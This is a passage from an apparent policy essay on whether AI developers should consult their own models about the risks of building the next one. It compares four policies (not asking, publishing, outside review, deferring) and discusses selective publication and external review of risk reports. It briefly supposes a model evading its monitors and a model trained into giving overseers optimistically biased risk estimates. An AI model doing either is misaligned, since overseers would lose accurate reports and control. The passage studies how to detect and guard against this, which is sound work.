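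The forecasting results of 2026 do not settle the dispute. AI has matched superforecasters when forecasting about a month ahead, a range at which Barak and Edelman expected it to do well. In the 25-year forecasts that Tetlock collected, specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, so the value of expertise over long periods seems to depend on the subject. If Barak and Edelman are right, ForecastBench's longer-range questions should eventually show that the best forecasters' lead over simple rules shrinks as the horizon lengthens.

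But developers do not always need a ten-year forecast. Some effects of a new model would appear within months, such as criminals misusing it or the model evading its monitors. AI could give useful warnings about these even if nobody can forecast that far ahead.

### Four policies

It is unclear whether any developer formally asks its own AI systems what the next model will lead to before deciding to build it. A developer considering this would have four broad options.

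| Policy | What it assumes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Do not ask | Staff forecast at least as well without the AI | Staff miss a danger that the AI would have pointed out |
| Ask and publish | Readers can judge the answer, and publishing it does little harm | The developer publishes selectively, or rivals speed up in response |
| Ask, but require outside checks | Reviewers are independent, see the evidence and can delay the decision | Reviewers see too little or have too little time, or approve a forecast that nobody can verify |
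| Ask and defer | The AI judges better than people on questions that people cannot check | One hidden bias settles the matter, and people may be unable to reverse the result |

Not asking AI for advice protects managers from a persuasive but mistaken report. But a rule against asking would be hard to enforce among staff who work with AI all day, and it would leave the decision to people who share the company's commercial interests. Most human forecasters have also underestimated AI progress.

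Publishing a forecast lets outsiders criticise it, but a developer could ask the question in many ways and publish only the mildest answer. If the answers averaged a 0.4 probability of serious harm, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the lowest of 20 would be about 0.21 on average. The developer could prevent this by registering the wording and the number of attempts in advance, then releasing every answer. Publication could still do harm, because a forecast that the next model will greatly speed up research might lead rivals to hurry.

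People have the most experience with outside checks, although reviewers have so far checked developers' own risk reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes procedures for external review and redactions. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report, then prepared a second review and expected Anthropic to revise the public version to match it. In November, METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, but readers could not examine that evidence.

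Reviewers of AI advice could put the same question to versions of the model saved before and after its final training, and to systems from other developers. If the model's risk estimate fell after final training that gave it no new evidence, the training might have biased its estimates toward optimism.

Such checks take time. Anthropic has begun an experiment in which it waits 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly short. Fourteen days would be enough to put a list of questions to the new model, but not to run the tests Greenblatt describes. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks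 to improve security and alignment. A delay of that length would give reviewers more time.

Full deference is the hardest policy to justify today, because nobody has shown that an AI has better strategic judgment than people. A developer could instead defer only to warnings. It would delay the next model and call in reviewers if the AI warned of danger, but would never proceed on the AI's reassurance alone. This rule would limit the damage from an AI that its developer had made too optimistic, though such an AI would still miss many dangers. The rule would not work with an AI that warned about everything.

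It would also put a developer that adopted it alone at a disadvantage. Anthropic argues that a pause by a single company would mainly change which company is ahead, and that a credible joint pause needs agreed rules about what starts it, what ends it and who decides. Several developers could agree that a warning from one company's adviser would trigger an outside review at all of them.
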